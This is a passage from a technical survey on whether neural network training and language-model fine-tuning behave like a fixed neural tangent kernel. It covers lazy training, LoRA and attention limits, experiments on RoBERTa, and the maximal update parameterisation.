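Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, accept the theorem but argue that width isn't the real cause. They call training "lazy" when the loss falls substantially while the Jacobian hardly changes. One gradient step lowers the loss by a fraction of about $\eta\|\nabla L\|^2/L$ and changes the Jacobian by a fraction of at most $\eta\|\nabla L\|\,\|\nabla^2f\|/\|J\|$. For squared loss, dividing the second by the first gives, up to a factor of two,

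$$\kappa=\|r\|\,\frac{\|\nabla^2 f\|}{\|J\|^2}$$

Training is lazy if the residual times the curvature, divided by the squared gradient, is far below 1. It can also be lazy when this ratio is larger.

In the earlier one-weight network, with outputs $w^2$ on $u$ and $w$ on $o$, training had to raise the output on $u$ by 8, so the residual has size 8. The first and second derivatives of $w^2$ at $w=1$ are both 2, which gives $\kappa=8\times2/4=4$. Training was far from lazy, and the output on $o$ rose twice as much in the linearised model as in the real network.

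If we now subtract the starting outputs and multiply by 100, the outputs become $100(w^2-1)$ and $100(w-1)$. We again raise the first by 8. Both derivatives are 100 times larger and the residual is the same, so $\kappa$ falls to 0.04. The real network stops at $w=1.0392$ and the linearised one at $w=1.04$, so their outputs on $o$ rise by 3.92 and 4. This single-weight network is now almost linear because a much smaller change in $w$ produces the same change in output.

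The hidden-layer example depends on scale in the same way. If we divide its output by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$, each weight has to move by 1 to raise the output by 1, at any width, and the second-order change can be as large as 0.5. Extra width then doesn't make training lazy, and the neurons keep changing even in the infinite limit. The view that useful training must change the kernel starts from this result.

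Liu and colleagues reply that multiplying a network's output by 100 is equivalent to shrinking its targets by 100, which nobody does in practice. In the networks that Jacot and colleagues studied, the residual stays of order 1 and $\kappa$ falls because the curvature does. Width doesn't make training lazy under the $1/n$ scale, but the standard starting scale, under which it does, isn't an arbitrary choice. Chizat and colleagues say that very large networks with more than two layers and independent random weights essentially need the standard scale, because otherwise their gradients explode or vanish. Such networks do become lazy as every layer widens. The practical question is whether useful networks are anywhere near wide enough for this to happen.

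Chizat and colleagues' experiments suggest that very wide networks don't train as fixed kernels. They made two standard image classifiers seven or eight times wider and trained each on CIFAR-10, both normally and in linearised form.

| Network | Test accuracy, normal | Test accuracy, linearised | Training accuracy, linearised |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 8 times wider | 89.7% | 61.7% | 61.0% |
| ResNet-18, 7 times wider | 91.0% | 56.7% | 55.0% |

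Two older linear methods with hand-designed or random features reached 82% and 84%. The linearised networks did badly even on their training images, so part of the gap comes from slow optimisation. Chizat and colleagues mention a specially designed linearised network that reached 77%. But if the normal networks had followed their linearisations, they would also have done badly on their training images. Lee and colleagues' residual network shows that a large network can train almost linearly under suitable settings, but not that networks do so when people tune them for accuracy.

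### Logits, probabilities and narrow layers

Width makes only some outputs linear. Suppose that one applies a nonlinear function $\phi$ to the output $f$ of a very wide network. The second derivative of the result is

$$\phi''(f)\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^{\top}+\phi'(f)\,\nabla^2 f$$

The second term vanishes as the network widens, but the first doesn't, because the gradient doesn't shrink. Softmax is a function of this kind, so in an infinitely wide language model the kernel of the logits would stay constant during training, while the kernel of the probabilities would change.

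When there are only two possible tokens, the derivative of one token's probability $p$ with respect to its logit minus the other's is $p(1-p)$. The kernel for the probability is therefore $p^2(1-p)^2$ times the kernel for the logit difference. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.99 during training, the probability kernel shrinks more than 600-fold even if the logit kernel never changes.

Liu and colleagues tested this on a small three-class problem, using widths from 30 to a million. They computed the kernels for the logits and the softmax probabilities from the same network with the same weights. The logit kernel changed less and less as the width grew, while the probability kernel changed substantially at every width. Log-probabilities are also nonlinear in the logits, so increasing the width doesn't remove their variance correction either.

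The result also fails if a single layer is narrow, even if that layer is linear. In a network with three hidden layers, Liu and colleagues kept the outer two 10,000 neurons wide and varied the middle one's width from 3 to 1,000. The kernel's change during training fell roughly as one over the square root of the middle layer's width, so the narrowest layer determines the error of treating the kernel as fixed. LoRA adds narrow linear layers too, but alongside a frozen full-width matrix, and the analysis doesn't cover that case.

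### Corrections for finite width and depth

In a finite network, the kernel changes at a rate given by the residual times a third-order kernel, which takes three inputs and measures how the ordinary kernel responds to training on the third. The third-order kernel changes according to a fourth-order one, and so on indefinitely. *Neural Tangent Kernel: A Survey* (2022) describes this hierarchy and how to truncate it to get corrections up to order $1/n$. In *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025) found that their first-order formulas matched the kernel statistics of randomly sampled networks at widths as small as about 20.

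The corrections also depend on depth. For fully connected ReLU networks with $d$ layers of width $n$, Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that at random starting weights

$$\frac{\mathbb E[K(x,x)^2]}{\mathbb E[K(x,x)]^2}\asymp e^{5d/n}$$

where $\asymp$ means equal up to constant factors. The ratio would be exactly 1 if every draw gave the same kernel. They also calculated the average change in the kernel from one step of training on $x$ with squared loss. As a share of the kernel, and per unit of learning rate, it is of order $\frac{d^2}{n\,n_0}e^{5d/n}$, where $n_0$ is the number of inputs. At a fixed depth this falls as $1/n$, as in Lee and colleagues' measurements. If depth, width and input size all grow in proportion, it doesn't fall at all, and the kernel stays random however large the network becomes. "Wide" therefore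 has to mean wide compared with the depth.

A kernel that varies little between random draws of the starting weights may still change during training. Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*, trained convolutional networks with 2 to 32 layers and 16 to 256 channels to tell aeroplanes from frogs. They measured the kernel's rotation, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the kernel matrices before and after training. Rotation generally increased with the ratio of depth to channels, even when the starting weights were small enough that the initial kernel hardly varied between draws. With those small weights and 256 channels, adding layers increased the rotation tenfold but barely changed how much the initial kernel varied. Very deep networks are hard to train from such weights, so some of the extra rotation may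 come from longer training.

Rotation also doesn't measure overall growth of the kernel. In the convolutional networks with the lowest ratios, the kernel kept nearly the same direction, but its size changed by an amount comparable to its starting size. The kernel stayed close to constant only in the fully connected networks with low ratios and larger starting weights.

Depth alone is unlikely to rule out a fixed kernel in language models. GPT-3 had 96 layers and a width of 12,288. At that depth-to-width ratio of 1 to 128, $e^{5d/n}$ is only 1.04. The formula doesn't strictly apply, because transformers have residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. Matveev and colleagues note that with suitable scaling of the added branches, residual networks reach the same limit whether width or depth grows first, so the ratio no longer determines the limit.

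### What is proved for attention

The standard proofs don't apply to attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. An attention head scores each pair of tokens by taking the inner product of a query vector and a key vector and dividing it by the square root of their dimension. A softmax turns the scores into the weights the head uses to mix information from the tokens. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Infinite attention*, point out that the number of scores depends on the length of the text, not on the width of the network. Increasing the dimension of the vectors therefore doesn't average away the randomness in the scores, and all of a head's outputs share the same random mixing weights even at infinite width.

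Hron and colleagues recover a well-behaved limit by also letting the number of heads grow to infinity, so that the average runs over heads. Dividing the scores by the dimension of the query and key vectors, instead of its square root, also gives a limit. But if the queries and keys are independent, all the scores go to zero and the head averages every token equally. To get usable formulas with the standard square-root scaling, they had to replace the softmax with the identity function. Their best attention kernel classified 86.1% of film reviews correctly, compared with 85.0% for a linear model on averaged word vectors and 97.4% for the best systems of the time.

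Later work has extended the theory, but it still does not fully describe models used in practice. *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers* (2026) shows that with many independent heads the eNTK converges to a fixed kernel, including the part that comes from training the attention weights. But real models have a limited number of heads in each layer, and *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (2025) reports that layers with finitely many heads behave significantly differently from the infinite-head limit. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) proves that training converges if the kernels of the attention layers stay well-conditioned, meaning that no direction becomes too slow to learn. This condition is hard to guarantee in advance, though one can check it during training. It is also much weaker than requiring the kernel to stay constant.

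In *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*, Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026) calculate that a simplified attention network would need a width above $10^{24}$ to train as a fixed kernel, even on images of digits. This is weak evidence about transformers. The network's attention step has no trained weights and mixes whole training examples, not tokens within a text, so it acts as fixed preprocessing for an ordinary two-layer network. The width also comes from an upper bound on the error, which can establish that a width is sufficient but not that it is necessary.

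### Assumptions that language models break

Lee and colleagues' theorem requires $\lambda_{\min}>0$, which in a finite network means the model could adjust its outputs on all the training examples independently. The eNTK on a training set can't have more nonzero eigenvalues than the model has weights. Meterez and colleagues' pretraining run had 20 training tokens for every weight, with a full set of logits to fit at each token, so nearly all of the kernel's eigenvalues must have been zero. The theory also assumes that the dataset stays fixed as the width grows, but larger language models are trained on more data. Lee and colleagues found that the linearisation error grows with the size of the dataset. Fine-tuning on a few dozen examples fits the assumption much better.

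Training time is also a problem. Jacot and colleagues fix the length of training and then let the width grow, but a real model has a fixed width and trains for a very long time. Chizat and colleagues' bound on the gap between the real and linearised outputs grows with the square of the number of steps. In pretraining the residuals never shrink to zero, so the training signal summed over the run keeps growing. With cross-entropy loss, some logits also grow without limit when the model can fit its training set. Lee and colleagues saw the error become much worse late in such runs if the real and linearised models had already separated before the logit growth became steady.

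In practice, training also uses Adam and often learning rates above the theorem's threshold. The theorem covers neither, though one-step predictions may still be accurate.

The most important assumption that fine-tuning breaks is random initialisation. The averages and cancellations that make wide networks linear rely on independent random weights, and pretraining destroys that independence. The infinite-width kernel is also the same whatever text the model trained on, so it can't explain why pretrained weights are a better starting point than random ones. Any argument that fine-tuning is nearly linear therefore has to rely on properties of the pretrained weights.

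## The view that fine-tuning a language model is nearly linear

Fine-tuning starts from weights that already predict text well. If these weights also come close to solving the new task, the residuals are small, the weights need to move only a short distance, and the kernel at the pretrained weights may stay accurate for the whole run. This argument does not require random weights. In Chizat and colleagues' ratio $\kappa$, the residual multiplies the network's curvature, so a small residual can make training lazy even where the curvature is large.

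Malladi and colleagues made this argument precise and proved a version of it. They tested it on RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million weights and is tiny by current standards.

### Tasks that are nearly solved before training

Their definition of kernel behaviour sets two conditions on each logit $f$. For any fixed input $x$, with $\theta_0$ the pretrained weights and $\theta_t$ the weights after $t$ steps of fine-tuning, they require

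$$f(x;\theta_t)-f(x;\theta_{t-1})\approx\nabla f(x;\theta_{t-1})\cdot(\theta_t-\theta_{t-1})$$

$$\nabla f(x;\theta_t)\approx\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$$

The first condition, called "linearization", is the one-step accuracy defined earlier. The second, "fixed features", requires every logit's gradient to keep its value from before fine-tuning. This is slightly stronger than requiring a fixed kernel, because the gradients could all rotate together without changing their inner products.

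A task is "natural" for a family of pretrained models if the starting residual on every example goes to zero as the models get wider. An infinitely wide pretrained model would then give the right answer to every example with full confidence before any fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on a natural task satisfies both conditions in the limit of infinite width, for any fixed number of steps. The theorem covers transformers and allows pretraining to change the features freely.

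The proof uses the fact that a gradient step multiplies the learning rate by the residual. If the residuals shrink as a power of the width, fine-tuning at the pretraining learning rate is equivalent to training with ordinary-sized residuals at a much smaller rate. Yang and Hu had already described how infinitely wide networks behave when the learning rate scales with width in different ways. Their results imply that reducing the learning rate this way moves a network from feature learning to the fixed-kernel regime. The same network at the same learning rate can therefore learn features in pretraining and follow a fixed kernel in fine-tuning. The residuals stay small throughout the run, as the proof requires, because each step changes the outputs by an amount at most proportional to the residual.

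In this limit the outputs hardly change, so the linearization condition could hold simply because both sides go to zero. Malladi and colleagues rule this out by dividing both sides by the largest starting residual.

The assumption of a natural task suits classification better than text generation. A film review is usually either positive or negative, and a good enough model can be almost certain which. But in an open-ended answer, the residuals can't all vanish, however good the model is. The theorem therefore doesn't cover fine-tuning a chatbot on sample conversations, whether or not that fine-tuning is nearly linear in practice.

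### Why the prompt matters

Whether a classification task is natural also depends on how one presents it. RoBERTa is a masked language model, trained to fill in words blanked out of a text. To classify a film review, one can append "It was" and a blank, then compare the logits of "great" and "terrible" for the blank. The task is then a special case of the pretraining task. The older method puts a new classifier on top of the model's internal summary of the text and trains the classifier and the model together. If the classifier starts with random weights, the residuals in a two-class task start at about one half, however wide or well trained the model is.

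Malladi and colleagues measured the effect of the prompt by comparing fine-tuning with kernel regression, which fits the training examples using only the kernel at the pretrained weights and never updates the network. On customer reviews, with 16 training examples per class, both methods scored 93% when given a prompt. Without one, fine-tuning scored 86.6% and kernel regression 67.5%. The prompt's wording also mattered. When a bare blank replaced the worded prompt for film reviews, kernel regression's score fell from 88.3% to 78.3%, while fine-tuning still reached 88.1%.

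The measured residuals support the theory less well. Malladi and colleagues compared RoBERTa-base with RoBERTa-large, which is a third wider, on nine two-class tasks. The average residual fell on four tasks, rose on three and stayed the same on two. They note that the larger model is also deeper, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of width. But most residuals were not small in either model. A fifty-fifty prediction gives a residual of 0.5, and only the three tasks that involved judging reviews averaged 0.32 or less.

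On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, the average residual in RoBERTa-base was 0.56, worse than a coin flip. Fine-tuning on MRPC still passed the tests for kernel behaviour on most of the training sets, so small residuals can't explain the kernel behaviour there.

### Fourteen tasks

The main experiment covered 14 classification tasks, with 16 or 64 training examples per class and five random training sets for each. Fine-tuning ran for 32 steps per training example, which makes 1,024 steps for a two-class task with 16 examples per class. Each batch held 2 to 8 examples. Malladi and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.01 for stochastic gradient descent and from 0.00001 to 0.00005 for Adam, and chose the settings and the checkpoint that did best on a validation set. (For Adam they used a different kernel, based on the signs of the gradients.)

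The theory describes a limit and gives no thresholds for a real model, so they set three by hand:

- Kernel regression had to reach at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's score.
- For linearization, they put the final fine-tuned weights into the straight-line expansion around the pretrained weights. The result had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning.
- For fixed features, the average relative change in the kernel's entries had to be below 2.0.

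By these criteria, kernel regression consistently matched fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 tasks consistently showed kernel behaviour. The table gives accuracies for four of the tasks, using stochastic gradient descent.

| Task | No training | Fine-tuned, 16 per class | Kernel, 16 per class | Fine-tuned, 64 per class | Kernel, 64 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 79.0% | 89.0% | 88.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
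| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 53.1% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 68.9% | 66.5% |
| SNLI (the same, with three possible answers) | 49.8% | 65.7% | 57.8% | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| TREC (what kind of thing does a question ask for?) | 27.4% | 80.3% | 56.0% | 93.2% | 77.8% |

The linear approximation works well on SST-2. With 16 examples per class, fine-tuning with Adam raised accuracy to 88.3%. The approximation, evaluated at the same final weights, scored 87.5%, recovering about nine tenths of the improvement.

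The near-linear view fails most clearly on TREC. The prompt only added a blank and a colon before the question, and Malladi and colleagues suggest that this gave the model too little information about the task. Fine-tuning made up for the poor prompt by changing the features. The average relative change in the kernel's entries was 2.87 with 16 examples per class and 9.63 with 64.

On MNLI, another three-answer test of whether one sentence follows from another, fine-tuning with Adam on 16 examples per class raised accuracy from 48.1% to 56.8%. The expansion at the fine-tuned weights scored 43.6%, which is lower than the model's accuracy before fine-tuning.

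The thresholds are loose. On customer reviews, the pretrained model scored 86.2% without training, which is 92% of the fine-tuned score, so a method that learned nothing would have passed the first test. A kernel whose entries all grew by a factor of 2.9 would pass the third. The measured changes on the review tasks were well below that limit but not negligible. With 16 examples per class, the average entry changed by 39% on SST-2 and by 14% on a second set of film reviews. With 64, the figures were 66% and 37%. Accuracy is also a loose measure because it depends only on which answer has the highest logit, so two models can agree on every answer and still have very different logits.

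The pretrained model's accuracy doesn't explain the kernel's successes and failures either. On RTE, which has two possible answers, the pretrained model was barely better than chance, yet the kernel matched fine-tuning. On SNLI, which has three, the pretrained model was well above chance, but the kernel fell far short of fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues attribute the failure on SNLI to the prompt, which puts "Maybe" between two sentences where it makes no grammatical sense, but they also call the results on such tasks a mystery.

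More data doesn't reliably bring kernel regression closer to fine-tuning either. On MRPC, the gap between them was 0.5 points with 16 examples per class, 3.6 with 64 and 8.5 with 512. Between 16 and 512 examples per class, the gap grew from 6.2 to 11.0 points on MNLI and shrank from 24.3 to 9.0 on TREC, which is still large. The kernel thus seems most reliable with a few dozen examples, when fine-tuning has little data to learn from.

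On AG News, a dataset of news articles to sort by topic, kernel regression came within about two points of fine-tuning, so a nearly linear run should be able to solve the task. But none of the Adam runs passed the linearization test. Malladi and colleagues explain that a very small learning rate would probably have been enough to solve the task, but they chose the rate with the best validation score, which was larger and took training out of the linear regime.

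### What LoRA and linear probing do to the kernel

To see how LoRA changes the kernel, consider a layer that turns its input $x$ into $Wx$, and let $g$ be the gradient of a logit with respect to the layer's output. When all of $W$ trains, the layer contributes $(g\cdot g')(x\cdot x')$ to the kernel between two texts, where the primes mark the second text. With LoRA the layer computes $Wx+BAx$, and its contribution is

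$$(g\cdot g')(Ax\cdot Ax')+(B^{\top}g\cdot B^{\top}g')(x\cdot x')$$

Since $B$ starts at zero, only the first term is nonzero at first. It equals the full contribution, except that the random matrix $A$ projects both inputs onto fewer dimensions, for instance from 768 down to 8. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, random projections onto enough dimensions roughly preserve inner products. Malladi and colleagues use this lemma to prove that LoRA's starting kernel is close to the full one if the rank is high enough.

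The proof requires a rank far higher than the usual 8. For 32 training examples, its formula needs a rank of about 360 to guarantee, with 95% probability, that no entry is off by more than half of the largest possible entry, and it gives no guarantee at rank 8. The typical error is smaller than this worst case. After a projection to 8 dimensions, two perpendicular inputs have an inner product of roughly 0.35 times the product of their lengths, with a random sign. If 24 LoRA matrices contribute equally, these errors partly cancel, and the ratio falls to about 0.07.

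In the experiments, a LoRA rank of 8 worked reasonably well. With 64 examples per class, the LoRA kernel and the full kernel both scored 89.2% on SST-2. On RTE, the LoRA kernel scored 63.5% and the full kernel scored 66.5%.

This similarity holds only for the starting kernel. As $B$ grows, the second term appears, so LoRA's kernel changes even in a single linear layer, where the kernel for full fine-tuning would stay constant. To prove that LoRA also shows kernel behaviour, Malladi and colleagues let the rank grow in proportion to the width, which nobody does in practice. LoRA runs also often use larger learning rates than full fine-tuning. The highest rate Malladi and colleagues tried with Adam was 0.0004 for LoRA and 0.00005 for full fine-tuning.

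When there is no prompt, linear probing makes fine-tuning change the features less. This means training the new classifier with the rest of the model frozen, then fine-tuning everything together. If the classifier is a matrix $V$ and the hidden state is $h$, the logits are $Vh$ and the gradient of the loss with respect to $h$ is $V^{\top}r$, where $r$ is the residual. With a random $V$, the residual is large and the gradient points in an arbitrary direction, so the first steps distort the features to suit an untrained classifier. After probing, the residuals on the training examples are smaller, and the gradient passes through a classifier that already separates the classes.

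Malladi and colleagues first used linear probing in all their runs without prompts. They reasoned that training that stays close to its starting point should start from a good classifier. Even after probing, there was a 19-point gap between the kernel and fine-tuning on customer reviews without a prompt. A probe can fit 32 examples in a 768-dimensional space almost perfectly without finding a rule that works on other reviews, so small training residuals don't mean that the pretrained features suffice.

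### Penalising distance from the pretrained weights

Instead of looking for tasks on which the weights stay close, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues force them to. They add a penalty to the loss,

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

which pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values $\theta_0$ with strength $\lambda$. To keep the penalty from getting in the way of learning, they apply the pull only where it would not raise the training loss.

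For squared loss and very small gradient-descent steps, they first bound how far the weights can move. Without a penalty, the bound grows in proportion to the training time. With one, it levels off at a value inversely proportional to $\lambda$. They then bound the gap between the outputs of the real network and of its linearised model. Let $R_0$ be the distance between the pretrained outputs and the targets, $M$ the fastest rate at which the outputs can change as the weights move, $L_J$ the Jacobian's Lipschitz constant, and $t$ the training time (the number of steps times the learning rate). Then

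$$\text{gap}(t)\le2M^2R_0\left(\frac{4L_JR_0}{\lambda}+1\right)\left(t-\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}\right)$$

A stronger penalty shrinks the term with $L_J$, which comes from the network's curvature, but the 1 next to it remains. The last bracket also keeps growing with time, so as $\lambda$ goes to infinity, the bound approaches $2M^2R_0t$ rather than zero.

The proof compares a real network trained with the penalty to a linearised model trained without it. An infinitely strong penalty would hold the real network at its pretrained outputs, while the linearised model would keep learning and move away from them. The limit $2M^2R_0t$ is the furthest the linearised model could have moved by time $t$. A penalty can therefore make the network more linear and still increase its distance from this linearised model.

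The bound is also informative only for a short time. Training never increases either model's error on the training set, so both stay within $R_0$ of the targets and within $2R_0$ of each other. With a strong penalty, the theorem gives a tighter bound than $2R_0$ only while $t$ is below $1/M^2$, when most of the training is still to come. By then the linearised model has removed at most 86% of its error along the kernel's fastest-learning direction, and at most 2% along a direction with an eigenvalue a hundred times smaller.

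Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also measured the gap, using RoBERTa-base with rank-8 LoRA, cross-entropy loss and AdamW, a variant of Adam. The learning rate was 0.0004 on CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if sentences are grammatical, and 0.0005 on SST-2. They trained for ten epochs, and the figures in the table come from a single point in training.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Distance moved, CoLA | Output gap, CoLA | Accuracy, CoLA | Distance moved, SST-2 | Output gap, SST-2 | Accuracy, SST-2 |
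|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 80.4% | 0.37 | 2.64 | 91.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.32 | 80.2% | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |

The penalty keeps the weights closer to their pretrained values, and a moderate penalty does not reduce accuracy. Good solutions therefore exist near the pretrained weights, which supports part of the argument for near-linearity. The penalty has a weaker effect on the gap between the outputs of the real and linearised models. On CoLA, the strongest penalty cut the distance moved by 71% but the gap by only 28%, and accuracy fell by five points. On SST-2, going from the weakest penalty to none increased the distance from 1.59 to 2.52, but the gap shrank from 3.40 to 2.79. Distance from the pretrained weights is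 therefore a poor predictor of the gap.

The remaining gaps are also large. On SST-2, the KL divergence between the two models' predictions was 0.54 without a penalty and 0.32 with the strongest penalty. If these are averages per review, 0.32 is about the divergence between a model that assigns an answer 90% probability and one that assigns it 53%.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues state that their analysis covers only fine-tuning with the penalty. They suspect that ordinary fine-tuning often constrains the model in a similar way, but leave the proof to later work.

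They also propose using the starting kernel to forecast how well fine-tuning will go. The forecast uses the kernel's condition number, which is the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue after adding a small constant to both. A high ratio means that some directions learn much more slowly than others. Across four datasets, with the same layers trained each time, those with higher condition numbers mostly had lower accuracy. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and within a single dataset the condition number predicted little. On the IMDb film reviews, training layers 0 and 11 instead of layer 0 alone raised the condition number from 179 to 5,899, while accuracy barely changed, from 89.56% to 89.50%.

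### Larger models

Many of the models people now fine-tune are hundreds of times larger than RoBERTa-base. The evidence for these larger models is encouraging, but it comes from different measurements.

Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, wanted to predict how a model would perform after training on many different combinations of tasks, without retraining it for each one. They instead fitted the linearised model around the starting weights. They report first-order errors under 1% for models of up to 34 billion weights. Across four kinds of task, their errors ranged from 0.43% for simulated robot control to 2.40% for small transformers that do modular arithmetic.

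Like Li and colleagues' figures, these errors are relative to the whole output rather than to the change in output. One of the four tests used Qwen3-8B and had an error of 0.51%, but it varied the worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. The low errors are good evidence that the linearised model can replace retraining when one only needs overall scores, but weaker evidence that it can predict small changes to individual logits.

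The most direct measurement of the kernel in larger models comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to judge the sentiment of financial texts. The cosine similarity between the kernel matrix at the start of training and the matrix during training stayed above 0.99, although the kernel's overall size changed.

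A change in size alone does little harm to a prediction about the end of training. If the kernel doubles, training with a fixed kernel passes through the same outputs in half the time. A prediction for a single step from the starting kernel would be wrong by a factor of two, but one can correct that by measuring the new size. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this. If the cosine is at least $1-\varepsilon$, training follows the starting kernel at a varying speed, plus a disturbance of at most

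$$\frac{\sqrt{2\varepsilon}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

times the product of the learning rate, the starting kernel's size and the residual's size. For a cosine of 0.99, this factor is 14%.

That 14% is a share of the strongest effect the kernel could have, and most of what a model learns in fine-tuning may be much weaker. Suppose a kernel has two eigenvalues, 100 and 1, and training raises the smaller one to 10. The model now learns ten times faster along the weak direction, but the cosine between the old and new kernels is still 0.996. The alignment scores for LLaMA 3-8B's hidden states in *Where You Backpropagate Matters* can miss this kind of change too. If the new skill in a fine-tuning run depends on a direction that was weak in the pretrained model, the kernel can change substantially along that direction and still look almost constant overall.

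## The view that useful training must change the kernel

Fine-tuning can be nearly linear only if the pretrained weights already contain useful features, which pretraining has to create from random weights. On this view, no fixed kernel can describe how pretraining does this. A fixed kernel sets in advance how much training on one text affects the output on every other text. Before training, the kernel depends only on the architecture and the random weights, so it can't reflect what any word means. When a model learns that two differently worded sentences make the same point, training on either one affects its outputs differently than before, which means its kernel has changed.

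Infinitely wide networks can fit their training data with a fixed kernel, which seems to contradict the view that useful training must change it. Yang and Hu show that whether the kernel stays fixed depends on how the outputs and the learning rate scale with width. With a different scaling, the kernel changes however wide the network is.

### Hidden units that move at any width

Their simplest example has one hidden layer of $n$ units and a single number $x$ as input:

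$$f(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n v_i\,\phi(u_i x)$$

All the weights start as independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and both layers train. The sum is divided by $n$, where the kernel parameterisation would divide it by $\sqrt n$, and the learning rate is $\eta n$, so it grows with the width. The derivative of the output with respect to $u_i$ is $v_i\,\phi'(u_ix)\,x/n$. With residual $r$, a gradient step therefore changes $u_i$ by

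$$\Delta u_i=-\eta\,r\,v_i\,\phi'(u_ix)\,x$$

The factors of $n$ cancel, so each hidden unit moves by the same amount whatever the network's width, unlike in the kernel parameterisation.

To see the effect on the first-order prediction, let $\phi$ be the identity, let $x=1$, and write $s$ for $-\eta r$. A step adds $s\,v_i$ to $u_i$ and $s\,u_i$ to $v_i$, so the new output is

$$\frac1n\sum_i(v_i+s\,u_i)(u_i+s\,v_i)=f+s\cdot\frac1n\sum_i(u_i^2+v_i^2)+s^2f$$

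The middle term is the first-order prediction, and the average inside it is the kernel, rescaled to absorb the factor of $n$ in the learning rate. The last term is the remainder, which is close to zero on the first step because a wide network's output starts close to zero under this scaling. Once the output has moved away from zero, the remainder is $s^2f$ at every width. In the kernel parameterisation it would be $\eta^2r^2f/n$, which vanishes as the network widens.

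The rescaled kernel starts at 2. If the steps are tiny, it grows to $2\sqrt{1+f^2}$ by the time the output reaches $f$, so raising the output from 0 to 1 increases the kernel by 41% at any large width. In the kernel parameterisation, the formula is $2\sqrt{1+f^2/n}$, and the same change in output increases the kernel by 0.5% at a width of 100 and by 0.005% at a width of 10,000.

Yang and Hu then consider every way of scaling each layer's weights, their starting size and the learning rate by powers of the width $n$. Some choices make the outputs diverge, and others leave them unchanged by training in the infinite-width limit. They prove that each of the remaining choices either changes the hidden activations by an amount that doesn't vanish or makes the output follow a fixed kernel, but never both. The usual set-up follows a fixed kernel because its learning rate has to shrink as $1/n$ to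 keep the logits finite, and at that rate the hidden activations stop changing in the limit. Yang and Hu propose an alternative, the maximal update parameterisation (μP), in which every layer changes as much as it can without instability.

The theorem covers fully connected networks with one of two smooth nonlinearities, trained for a number of steps that doesn't grow with the width. It describes only the infinite-width limit, and Yang and Hu point out that real networks with the usual set-up, which are finite, do learn features. Feature learning also doesn't always rule out a fixed kernel. In a linear network where only the first layer trains, the features can change while the output follows a fixed kernel exactly.

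### What a fixed kernel leaves unlearned

Word2Vec is an early method for learning word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. It trains a linear network to predict a missing word from the words around it. Each input word has its own first-layer weights, which are its embedding. In a wide network, the random starting embeddings of different words are nearly perpendicular, so the kernel between two words is close to zero. If the kernel stays near zero during training, almost nothing the network learns from "cat" carries over to "kitten".

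Now suppose "purrs" often follows both "cat" and "kitten", and training raises its logit from 0 to 1 after each. Under the $1/n$ scaling, both embeddings move towards the output vector for "purrs", and so towards each other. In an infinitely wide network trained in tiny steps, their inner product, averaged over coordinates, rises from 0 to 0.37. If a further small step raises the logit of "vet" after "cat", it also raises it 15% as much after "kitten". The starting kernel would have predicted no change after "kitten".

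Yang and Hu trained Word2Vec on 100 million characters of Wikipedia and tested the embeddings on analogies, such as which word is to "queen" as "man" is to "woman". The infinitely wide feature-learning network answered 43.3% correctly, and a network of width 1,024 answered 42.6%. With a larger extract of Wikipedia, the scores were 56.5% and 55.7%. The embeddings stay random in the fixed-kernel limit, so the network in effect picks at random from about 71,000 words and scores almost zero.

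That zero is derived from the theorem, not measured in a training run. The test also evaluates the embeddings directly, so any method that leaves them unchanged will fail. A network with a fixed kernel could still learn to predict missing words in contexts that resemble its training data word for word.

A similar argument applies to pretraining in general. One common way to reuse a pretrained network is to discard its last layer and train a new one on the hidden activations. The result depends only on the inner products of those activations. In the fixed-kernel limit, pretraining doesn't change these inner products, so the new layer does no better than it would on an untrained network. Yang and Hu prove that pretraining is also no help in this limit if the whole network is trained after the last layer is replaced.

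However, people who fine-tune language models usually keep the last layer, and the proof doesn't cover that case. With the last layer kept, pretraining could still help in the fixed-kernel limit by giving the model better starting outputs. But any further training would generalise from one text to another just as it would in an untrained network.

Yang and Hu tested a task of this kind with Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. They pretrained a network to find weights that adapt well in a few gradient steps, and kept the pretrained last layer for the test. They then gave the network one example of each of five new characters and had it classify further examples. A linear network with only eight hidden units reached 64.5% accuracy, compared with 41.7% for the fixed-kernel limit of the same architecture and 20% for guessing.

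### Lazy layers in deep transformers

μP has a practical use as well. The best learning rate for a narrow model stays close to the best for a wider one, so developers can tune a small model and reuse its settings. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, looked for a set-up that does the same for depth in language models.

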